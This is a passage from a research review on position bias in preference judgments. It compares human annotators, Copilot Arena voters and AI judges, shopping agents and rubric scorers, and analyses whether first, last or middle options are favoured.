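Wang and colleagues consider the gap small compared with the position bias of AI judges. But the figures they cite for the judges come from swap tests, which measure something different. If annotators chose by position in 40 per cent of pairs, favouring the first response in half of those pairs and the second in the other half, the gap would still be zero.

*PerSo* (2026), a test of how well people and language models judge persuasion, has a similar problem. The human annotators chose between two persuaders, and the correct answer was second in most of the cases they saw. Their preference for the second position is therefore partly a result of choosing correctly.

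### The same pairs in both orders

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, did show raters each pair of answers in both orders. They hired 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into 25 groups of three. Each group judged answers to one question. Each worker compared 15 pairs of answers from different language models twice, which made 30 choices per worker and 2,250 in all. The instructions told them to open answer A, then answer B, and pick the one that was more coherent and better matched a reference answer.

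For each worker, the researchers counted the pairs in which the worker chose the same position both times, and divided by 15. The average was 20 per cent. This figure covers only the worse of the two directions, and Koo and colleagues don't say whether that was first or second place.

The workers' 20 per cent is below the 25 per cent that choosing at random would produce in each direction, but raters can contradict themselves without choosing at random. A rater with no position bias may still sometimes give a verdict that goes against their own preference. If this happens in only one of the two orders, the rater will have chosen either the first position twice or the second position twice.

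| Chance that a verdict goes against the rater's preference | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 20% | 16% | 16% |
| 28% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% (coin tosses) | 25% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20 per cent in many preference datasets. At that level, noise alone would produce at least 16 of the 20 percentage points. But those rates probably include disagreements between people, and one person's judgments should be more consistent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, noise would explain less than half of the 20 points.

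Knowing the rate in the other direction would resolve much of this. If it was also close to 20 per cent, the workers had no overall position bias and were just inconsistent. If it was 10 per cent, the order term would be about 0.35 in size, and the favoured position would win 59 per cent of comparisons between equally good answers.

Memory may have lowered both rates. Each worker saw both versions of a pair within the same 30 questions, and someone who remembered the first verdict could repeat it. *FiRE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate machine translation, left human raters out of its position test for this reason and called on other researchers to find a workaround. One option is to show each order to different people, which would reveal the average order term but not how often any one person's verdict follows the position.

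### Programmers who take the first suggestion

The largest position effect in public votes on AI output comes from programming. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that offers two completions of the code a programmer is writing. The completions come from different models and appear one above the other, in random order. Accepting one counts as a vote for its model.

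In *Copilot Arena*, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes over three months, and 86 per cent went to the top completion. An earlier LMArena blog post with the same title reported 82 per cent, when 833 users had voted. Since the order was random, better code at the top can't explain the result. If all the completions were equally good, 86 per cent would mean an order term of about 1.8. On the same assumption, the gap in Wang and colleagues' data would mean an order term of about 0.13 in the opposite direction.

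The top completion was also easier to accept, since it took only Tab, while the bottom one took Shift and Tab together. Chi and colleagues doubt that users were pressing Tab by reflex, because the median time to accept the top completion was 6 seconds. But 6 seconds may be long enough to read one short piece of code and ignore the other. Users who chose the bottom completion took a median of 9 seconds, and they took longer when the two completions were very similar. Similarity did not slow down users who chose the top one, which suggests that many of them never compared the two.

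The cascade model also predicts that users will favour the top completion. But if everyone who rejected the first completion went on to consider the second, each would have to be acceptable about 84 per cent of the time to give the top one its 86 per cent share. Users accepted far less than 1 per cent of the more than 4.5 million suggestions they received, although many probably appeared while they were typing and went unread. More likely, people who disliked the first completion often carried on typing without considering the second.

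*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused the Copilot Arena votes but kept only those for the second completion, because users may have accepted the first while barely looking at the other. An earlier study of programmers, *Grounded Copilot* (2022), reported that when participants looked through a list of code suggestions, the first information they received tended to anchor their judgment.

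These votes are a poor guide to paid ratings, because a programmer can take anything that works, or nothing, while a paid annotator has to compare two responses and pick one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are somewhere in between, since they are unpaid but come to the site to compare answers. No one seems to have published how often they choose the answer on the left. Analysts could calculate this from the site's released votes if the records include which side each answer appeared on.

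### What raters look at

Eye-tracking could show whether raters read one response more closely than the other. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they evaluated chatbot responses, and found that they read the responses they preferred differently from the ones they didn't. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements instead to follow annotators' reading. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) extends eye-tracking to pairs of AI images.

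This work mainly relates reading to preference, and relating reading to position would take a different analysis. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes an experiment suited to that analysis. Users compare two chatbot responses side by side while software records their gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. A different model is picked at random for each side, so neither side should have better responses on average. Researchers could therefore use the recordings to check whether people read one side more closely, and the votes to check whether they favour it.

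Gaze data would also show which response each person read first. In side-by-side displays, that isn't necessarily the one on the left, so the data would let an analyst separate a preference for the left response from a preference for the one read first. As in the snack experiments, though, looking longer at one response wouldn't prove that looking caused the choice.

### Choosing among four or more

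Nobody appears to have published a test for a U shape in any human preference dataset for AI. The nearest evidence comes from longer lists of answers written by people. In August 2009 Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, began shuffling answers with equal scores instead of listing them from oldest to newest. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that users were up to 30 per cent more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers.

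Part of that growth may be arithmetic, because a random order already puts the older of two answers first half the time, but the oldest of eight first only an eighth of the time. If first place always made an answer 30 per cent more attractive than it would be elsewhere, moving the oldest answer there would raise its share by 13 per cent in a list of two and by 25 per cent in a list of eight. The comparison also measures only the effect of first place, so it can't show whether the last answer gets a boost.

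Existing data could provide a much better test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a set of 60, with four responses to each, and chose a favourite. That makes about 300,000 choices, or 5,000 per prompt. If the survey shuffled the responses and recorded their order, each response would have appeared in each position about 1,250 times. Across all the choices, a gap of even half a percentage point in how often people chose two positions would be nearly four times its standard error, before adjusting for each person making 20 choices.

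Layout matters as well as order. A column of four responses has two middle positions that could do worse than the ends, but a two-by-two grid has none because every response is in a corner.

Zhang and colleagues also released a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons, for which they had one model write four responses at once to get more variety. If the display kept the order in which the model wrote them, an apparent preference for first place could be a preference for the kind of answer the model tends to write first.

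*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people. *PRISM-X* (2026) says that in the opening turn, participants rated responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because each response has its own rating, an analyst could test whether being shown last raises a response's score, not just whether the response is rated above the others.

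The later turns of the same conversations could help explain the puzzle in Wang and colleagues' data. After the opening turn, participants continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two of its responses at a time, about 19,000 times in all. Because both responses came from the same model, differences in model strength can't explain a gap between the ratings for the first and second positions. If the order on the screen was unrelated to content, a consistent gap would be a position effect, even though nobody saw the same pair in reverse.

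Koo and colleagues collected the longest lists. Six workers each ranked 13 responses to each of 50 prompts, 300 rankings in all. They spent about 5.8 minutes on each prompt, or 27 seconds per response, so fatigue could well have affected how they treated the later ones. But they ranked the responses by dragging them up and down a stack, and a worker who moved only a few would leave the rest where they started. Responses that started near the top would then finish there, even if the worker hadn't read them more closely or liked them more.

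## Which of two responses do AI judges favour?

Which response an AI judge favours depends on the judge and the task. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, tends to pick the second of two news summaries but the first of two identical products. Order usually matters most when the options are close in quality, and it can still affect judges that write out their reasoning first.

Early results looked simpler, with most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 favouring the first response. In the same year, *RLAIF*, a study of training chatbots on AI preference labels, found that the largest model it used as a judge picked the same position after the two responses were swapped in 18 per cent of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56 per cent. Random choices would give 50 per cent, so the smallest model may have followed position in most pairs or judged almost at random.

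These results suggested that the bias favoured the first response and would fade as models improved. Neither idea has held up well.

### Judges that lean towards the second summary

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three AI judges compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. They sampled the pairs from the output of 16 summarising systems without selecting for close contests, so the set should include clear-cut pairs too. The judges could call a tie, but they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first.

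| Judge | Pairs where second won both times | Pairs where first won both times | Reported order term | Chance that the first of two equal summaries wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 38 | −0.11 | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 273 | 27 | −0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 794 | 1 | −2.35 | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues add their order term to one summary's score and subtract it from the other's, so the log-odds shift by twice the reported figure. The last column uses these doubled values (−0.22, −1.14 and −4.70) and ignores ties.

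Half the logarithm of the ratio between the counts also estimates the shift, which provides a rough check. For GPT-4o mini, counts of 27 and 273 give −1.16, very close to the fitted value. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts give about −3.3, but that estimate depends on the single pair in which the first summary won both times.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is by far the most extreme of the three. Its verdict changed with the order in 908 of the 1,000 pairs, including 113 in which it didn't pick the same position twice. Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively position-invariant, because the plausible range for its order term includes zero. But it may have a small lean, since a judge with no preferred position would produce a split as uneven as 68 to 38 less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, although each news article supplied about ten of them.

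Zhang and colleagues suggest that opposing biases cancel out when several judges are combined, but these three judges are all biased in the same direction. Their prompt always labels the first summary "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B". Some of the preference could be for the letter B rather than the second position, since one of Zheng and colleagues' judges had a name preference.

### What a majority for "A" can mean

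In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports the opposite lean for GPT-4o mini. The model compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and "A" won the majority on 21 of them. A judge with no preference would give a result this lopsided about 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model, gave A the majority on 17 questions, which is well within chance. Both judges could call a tie, and questions where ties won counted against A. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched pairs. When the judges scored the answers separately, A averaged 9.3 out of 10 and B 9.4.

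This result probably doesn't show position bias. Yagubyan describes A as the answer shown first, but also says that the order was random across trials. Answer A always came from GPT-4o mini, and answer B from the larger GPT-4o. If a vote for A meant a vote for GPT-4o mini's answer wherever it appeared, the effect of position would largely average out over 50 trials, and the 21 majorities would show a judge preferring its own answers. Yagubyan accepts that self-preference could explain part of the result.

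The repeated trials support that reading. If A had meant whichever answer came first, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would have switched between A and B as the order changed. Instead, on half of the questions, GPT-4o mini deviated from its usual verdict in no more than 4 per cent of trials.

Yagubyan also ran ten trials per question at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. GPT-4o mini departed from its usual verdict on a question in an average of 2.8 per cent of these trials. If position alone decided a question and the order was random, that figure would be about 38 per cent. So if the order still varied in these trials, position decided at most about two of the 29 questions. With the news summaries, also at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini followed position in 300 of 1,000 pairs.

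Other researchers test both orders but publish only the average, so readers cannot tell which position the judge favours. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Direct Advantage Regression*, where they compared the verdicts of ten AI judges with human labels. On pairs that tested harmlessness, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 55.6 per cent of the time when it compared the two responses directly. When it scored each response separately, its scores agreed with people 79.1 per cent of the time.

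A judge that always picks the same position averages 50 per cent agreement, so a strong position bias would produce a low figure like GPT-4's. But the average doesn't show which position GPT-4 favoured, or whether something else about the comparison made the task harder.

### Shopping agents that open two tabs

AI shopping agents also choose between two options, but they have to navigate to each one. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked them to put the better product in the cart. The agents wrote out their reasoning before every action and couldn't declare a tie.

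Each model went through 1,500 trials with 50 pairs of products in each of three versions of the experiment. In the first, the ratings within a pair could differ by up to 10 points out of 100 and the prices by up to 50 per cent. The second used new pairs with equal ratings, and the third used those same pairs with equal prices as well. Some pages carried a sales message, such as a claim that the product was a best seller, and the analysis adjusts for these messages.

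Cherep and colleagues report the gap between the two products' chances of being chosen. Because one of them has to be chosen, a gap of 50 percentage points in favour of the second means the first was chosen 25% of the time and the second 75%. The table converts the gaps for some of the models into the share of choices that went to the product viewed first.

| Model | Prices and ratings differ | Ratings equal | Ratings and prices equal |
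|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 49% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 53% | 42% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 50% | 41% | 28% |
| o3 | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51% | 37% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 45% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 35% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 94% | 96% | 96% |

In each of the two matched versions, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, and 12 of those 13 favoured the product they had viewed second. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, which took the first product almost every time and hardly responded to price, rating or sales messages. It may often have bought the first product without comparing it with the other. Thirty people made the same 1,500 choices between the unmatched pairs, and order shifted their choices by only 4 points, which could easily be chance.

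The agents may have favoured the product they viewed last because of its tab position rather than its recency. The product viewed first was always in the right-hand tab, so the favoured product was in the left-hand tab, which comes first in the list of open tabs that the agent receives.

The product viewed second was also easier to buy. An agent that had just opened its page could click "Add to Cart" immediately, while buying the other product meant switching tabs again, and the instructions warned against unnecessary actions. As with the Tab key in *Copilot Arena*, convenience may explain some of the advantage.

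The design doesn't match every trial with a reversed one, either. If each pair kept a single order throughout, chance differences in which products were on the left could easily move the shares by 7 points in either direction. Every model saw the same 50 pairs, so chance would tend to move all their shares the same way, and the agreement between 12 models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

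### Why close pairs show more bias

The same order term changes close verdicts far more than clear ones. The table shows how often the better summary should win in each position given GPT-4o mini's shift of 1.14 towards the second summary, again leaving ties aside.

| Better summary's chance with no order effect | When it comes first | When it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equally good) | 24% | 76% |
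| 73% | 47% | 89% |
| 88% | 70% | 96% |
| 98% | 95% | 99% |

Moving the summary changes its chance of winning by about 52 percentage points in the top row and 5 in the bottom row, so results from different tests are comparable only if their pairs are about equally hard.

An experiment with prices shows the same thing without any formula. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two identical products as text, one after the other, and asked them to recommend "Left" or "Right", with no option to call a tie. At equal prices, every model nearly always chose the first. When one product was priced 2 per cent higher, GPT-4o chose it in only 2 per cent of trials, whether it came first or second.

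Buecheler and colleagues use this to measure the advantage of first place as the extra cost at which the first product's share falls to half.

| Model | Extra cost that cancels the advantage of first place |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro, Llama-3.1-8B | more than 80% |

These figures don't rank the models by the size of their order terms. If first place adds k to the log-odds and each extra 1 per cent of cost subtracts s, the advantage disappears at an extra cost of k/s per cent. A model can therefore have a high figure because k is large or because s is small. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, has a high figure because its s is small. It chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 per cent of the time even when that product cost 80 per cent more.

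In the main experiment, the two products differed in price by up to 26 per cent, and in most trials one of them carried a sales claim. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent when the claim was weak. The 56.3 per cent figure includes many easy choices, so it understates the effect of order on close ones. The researchers also used only six pairs of products in each category, so the evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests.

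Writing out an answer doesn't seem to cause the bias. Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, chose the first product in 60.1 per cent of trials, and in every trial where the products and prices were identical.

The matched pairs in Cherep and colleagues' experiment also mostly fit this explanation. When the researchers equalised the prices of products that already had equal ratings, the order effect grew for 14 of the 17 models. But a fixed order term can't explain why GPT-5 significantly favoured the first product only in the unmatched trials, since closing the gap in quality should have strengthened that preference. This may be because the matched trials used different products.

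### One model, opposite directions

GPT-4o mini appears in all four of the studies that report a direction, so it shows how much the task matters.

| Study | Task | Comparisons | Ties allowed | Quality gap | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Judge two summaries | 1,000 pairs, both orders | Yes | Mixed | Second |
| Yagubyan | Judge two answers | 29 pairs, 50 times each | Yes | Small | Unclear |
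| Cherep and colleagues | Buy one of two products | 50 pairs, 1,500 trials | No | Small (equal price and rating) | Second viewed, in the left tab |
| Buecheler and colleagues | Recommend one of two products | 6 pairs, 24 trials per pair at each price | No | None at equal prices | First |

It also strongly favoured the first of two colours in Yin and colleagues' experiment. A developer who measured this model's order term on one task and used it to correct its verdicts on another could easily make the bias worse.

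Differences in labels and page layout may explain some of the disagreement. The quality of the options may too, because Yin and colleagues found that AI judges tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. The summaries come from a 2021 dataset, and a recent model might consider many of them poor, whereas the headphones in Buecheler and colleagues' sample prompt have 4.4 stars out of 5. Researchers could test this by giving one judge pairs of strong summaries and pairs of weak ones, with the same prompt and labels, and checking whether the position it favours changes.

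### Newer models and judges that reason

Newer models aren't reliably less biased. Claude Haiku 4.5 is among the most recent models in these studies and has the largest order term in the news summary test. But it could reply only with a letter, and more room to think might have reduced its bias.

The shopping agents give some idea of whether it would. Several of them, including GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant order effect when ratings and prices were equal. But Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the product it viewed second about three times as often as the first, and DeepSeek R1 also favoured the second product. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, which aren't reasoning models, showed no significant order effect either.

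Size within a family is a better guide. With everything matched, the first product's share was 47 per cent for GPT-5, 37 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 28 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although all three are reasoning models. The shares for GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions were also further from an even split the smaller the model, at 43, 33 and 96 per cent, but the smallest favoured the first product while the other two favoured the second. These results agree with the early finding in *RLAIF* that small models follow position more. GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, and their results may not carry over to later models.

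These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because all 17 agents had to write down their thoughts before acting. Zheng and colleagues' judges also explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, and most still tended to favour the first response. A proper test would show the same judge the same pairs in both orders, once asking for only a one-letter answer and once letting it reason first.

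Even then, verdicts could follow position less often for two reasons. Reasoning might shrink the order term, or it might leave that term unchanged and help the judge notice real differences in quality, so that fewer pairs seem close. In the second case, the bias would return in full whenever two responses were equally good. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by including some pairs of equal quality.

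### First against last, with no middle

When Claude Haiku 4.5 judges pairs of summaries, the order term of −4.70 means that last place gets a much larger bonus than first place. When GPT-4o judges identical products, first place gets the larger bonus. A pair has no middle, so neither result shows how an option placed between two others would do.

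## With three or more candidates, do AI judges favour both ends?

AI judges usually don't favour both ends. In most tests that report results for each position, AI models choose the first option most often and later ones less, with no clear rise at the end. Some models instead favour the last option or one in the middle. A few results do show a preference for both ends. The largest such effect is in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where Llama chose among three colours, and the others are a few percentage points.

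### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site and had AI agents buy one of eight products, displayed in two rows of four. The agents saw a screenshot of the page and had to explain their reasoning before choosing. For each of eight kinds of product, such as toothpaste and fitness watches, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

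They then fitted a choice model that scores each product on its features and adds one term for being in the top row and one for each of the first three columns. A product's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^score. The table shows the share of choices that each row and column would get under the fitted model if all eight products were identical.

| Model | Top row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
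|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

All three models favour the top row, but they differ in which columns they favour. GPT-4.1 favours the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. None favours both outer columns. The effects are large. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top offsets roughly a doubling of the price.

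These preferences can change with a model update. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a very weak preference for the bottom row, while the official release had a fairly strong preference for the top. The top row's share rose from about 48 to 64 per cent.

The grid is a poor test of an end-of-list boost. The model has only four position terms to describe the seven independent differences among eight places. It treats each column's effect as the same in both rows, so it can't represent an advantage specific to the bottom right-hand corner.

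### The same products in a plain list

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ranked list of text entries and no images, which is much closer to an AI judge's prompt. This time the choice model had a separate term for each position. The table again gives the shares for identical products.

| Place in the list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.2% | 27.4% | 16.5% |
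| Second | 15.9% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| Third | 15.7% | 12.7% | 21.8% |
| Fourth | 11.3% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| Fifth | 9.5% | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| Sixth | 8.0% | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Seventh | 5.2% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Last | 4.1% | 9.3% | 11.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4's shares fall with each position down the list, much as traditional click models assume attention does. GPT-4.1 strongly favours the first product and shows no clear trend after that. Its last product does slightly better than the seventh, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

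Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest to showing a rise at the end of the list, since it picks the product listed last more often than any listed fourth to seventh. But none of those differences is statistically significant, and it picks the product listed third most often. Gemini made only about 800 choices, compared with 4,000 for each of the other models.

One significant rise at the end appeared when the researchers told the agents to ignore position. GPT-4.1 then favoured the last product over the seventh by enough that, if all the products were identical, it would choose the last 11.4 per cent of the time and the seventh 7.9 per cent. However, the fourth product did as badly as the seventh, and the third and fifth did better than the last, so the rise looks more like part of an uneven pattern than an advantage for the end.

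### Images, quiz answers and longer lists

In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) gave models three or four images generated from the same prompt and asked which one best met the request. The judge saw each of 200 four-image sets in four rotated orders, so every image appeared once in each position. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, favoured the first image but not the last. It chose the first 52.5 per cent of the time, the second 20.4 per cent, the third 14.4 per cent and the fourth 12.8 per cent.

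The decline levels off towards the end. Four places are too few to tell whether the last one gets a slight boost or the curve is just flattening, but the pattern clearly isn't U-shaped. The preference remained when Seo replaced A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes, so the letter labels don't explain it.

With pairs, order usually matters most when the options are close in quality, but closeness made less difference here. When the images were shown in three different orders, Qwen's choice changed on 63 per cent of the prompts whose images had the most similar human ratings and on 54 per cent of those with the widest gaps.

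A larger model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, chose the first image 27.3 per cent of the time, close to the 27.8 per cent expected by chance. Its choice still changed with the order of the images on 43 per cent of prompts. Some of those changes may have occurred because the best images were hard to tell apart in quality.

Position preferences vary more widely in multiple-choice tests. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that several older models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models, tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. With five options, Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the middle, so a preference for the last of four may not carry over to a longer list.

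Labels can also make position bias harder to identify in these tests. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, but D was always last, so the models could have been avoiding either the letter or the position.

In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas, each answer reflecting the values of a different group of cultures. The first position had a mild advantage, and positions six to ten did about equally well. This is evidence against a boost for the last answer across models. But the figures combine all 17 models, so some could have favoured the end while others avoided it.

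Results from longer lists mostly add to the evidence for primacy. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates, with the correct answers spread evenly through the list. As the lists grew, the models' choices moved closer to the start. The shift persisted when the researchers numbered the candidates in reverse, so a preference for low numbers can't explain it.

When choosing materials to test from a very long list, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing after the first 100 places, according to *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026). Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list, but its picks clustered at particular positions. Both effects were much weaker when the models saw the candidates in small batches.

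AI recruiters may behave similarly. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as more likely to select a suitable candidate who appears early in the list and significantly less likely to select the same candidate at the end. This compares only the two ends, so it doesn't show how candidates in the middle fare.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares how people and AI agents chose from 48 songs. Its analysis suggests that a preference for early positions affected people's choices much more than the agents'.

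### Choosing a score from a rubric

An AI judge can face a list even when it assesses only one response. Developers often give it a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5, and it picks the description that fits best. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of those descriptions affects the choice.

Six judges scored each text ten times. The researchers changed the order of the rubric each time, so that every score appeared twice in each place. Each description kept its number when it moved. A judge that always gave a text the same score would therefore choose each place exactly 20 per cent of the time.

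The table covers 96 stories, each judged on six criteria, and 400 news summaries, each judged on four. The middle figure is the average share for the second, third and fourth places, calculated from the published shares for the first and last.

| Judge | Stories: first / middle / last | Summaries: first / middle / last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% / 18.2% / 18.9% | 27.8% / 18.5% / 16.8% |
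| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% / 20.1% / 20.6% | 20.3% / 19.5% / 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% / 19.1% / 21.2% | 20.9% / 18.5% / 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% / 19.4% / 24.3% | 18.4% / 19.6% / 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% / 17.9% / 24.9% | 21.6% / 18.0% / 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% / 18.9% / 29.3% | 11.5% / 19.0% / 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favours the first place, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favour the last. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B chose each end more often than the average middle place on both kinds of text, which appears to be a U-shaped pattern.

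The average for the middle places could hide one that is chosen more often, but the published results allow a rough check. The researchers also report a chi-squared statistic, which measures how uneven all five shares are. Together with the shares for the two ends, it limits how far any middle place's share can be from the middle average. The highest share a middle place could have is about 21.1 per cent for Gemma-3-12B on the summaries and about 20.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B on the stories.

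In those two cases, both ends beat every place between them. For the same two judges on the other kind of text, the most popular middle place might have matched or beaten the first place. Xu and colleagues also tested the judges on two sets of chatbot answers, and by the same calculation none of the judges showed a clear U. AI judges can therefore favour both ends of a rubric, but the effect is small and inconsistent, even for a single judge.

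More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce position bias. On the stories, GPT-OSS-20B's chi-squared statistic fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

The order of the rubric can affect which response wins. For prompts with four responses, Xu and colleagues ranked the responses twice, once by their average score over the ten different orders and once by their average over ten scorings in the usual order. The two rankings had different top responses on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

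Position bias may explain only part of why the top response changes when scores are averaged over different orders. A judge that scores the responses repeatedly in the usual order nearly always gives each one the same whole-number score, so two responses can easily tie for first. Averaging over different orders gives finer scores, which can break those ties. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall preference for any position, yet its top response changed on 21 to 38 per cent of prompts.

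A rubric can also list several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, for the judge to score in a single reply. Moving a criterion within that list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5.

### Why a rank correlation can miss a U shape

Some studies reduce position bias to a single correlation. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o rank six or seven responses to a prompt. Across pairs of responses, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the difference in the two responses' positions in the list and GPT-4o's preference between them. This correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together, −1 when one always falls as the other rises, and 0 when there is no overall tendency either way.

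The correlations were weak. Their absolute values were 0.056 to 0.118 when GPT-4o ranked the responses directly, and 0.041 to 0.100 when it first compared every pair. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o tended to favour earlier responses.

This measure would miss a U-shaped pattern with equal ends. Suppose a judge favours the first and last of seven responses equally. Both beat the fourth, which is three places from each. One result counts as a preference for the earlier response and the other as a preference for the later one. Every pair has a mirror image like this, so the correlation is zero however strongly the judge favours the ends. Like the order term for pairs, a correlation can show which end does better overall, but not whether both beat the middle.

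In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five responses 15,000 times. The correlation between a response's place in the prompt and its final rank was 0.047, so later responses tended to do slightly worse. A response's chance of coming top ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 per cent, depending on its place. These figures don't show whether the judges favoured both ends of the list.

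The table gives three invented patterns with a similar range. The correlations are based on the assumptions that each position adds a fixed bonus to a response's score and that the Bradley-Terry model then describes every pair.

| Invented pattern | Chance of coming top, first to fifth place | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 22.3%, 21.1%, 20.0%, 18.8%, 17.8% | 0.07 |
| U shape with a stronger start | 22.4%, 21.5%, 17.9%, 18.2%, 20.0% | 0.05 |
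| U shape with equal ends | 22%, 19%, 18%, 19%, 22% | 0 |

The reported 0.047 would fit the lopsided U at least as well as the steady decline. The shares for all five places would show which pattern occurred.

Other summary measures have the same weakness. *Beyond Utility* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI recommenders' accuracy when the right item always came first with their accuracy when it was placed at random. This comparison measures the advantage of first place but can't show whether last place has one too.

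### Lost in the middle

The main reason to expect a U shape from language models is a 2023 finding that they often use information near the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, a problem researchers called "lost in the middle". For example, a model might answer a question correctly when the relevant document comes first or last in a set of twenty, but not when it comes tenth.

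One proposed cause is causal attention. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers. In each layer, a token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Information from the first token can therefore reach the end of the text by more routes than information from any other token.

Suppose a text has five tokens and, in each layer, every token takes an equal average of itself and all the tokens before it. After one layer, the final token contains 20 per cent of each. But the second token is now half made up of the first, the third is one-third made up of it, and so on. When the final token averages them all again, the first token's share becomes

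(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 46 per cent.

Models also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to what the token already contained. The last row of the table represents this by having each token keep half its content in each layer and take the other half from the average.

| What the final token contains | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
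| After one layer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After two layers | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| After two layers, with residual connections | 21% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 36% |

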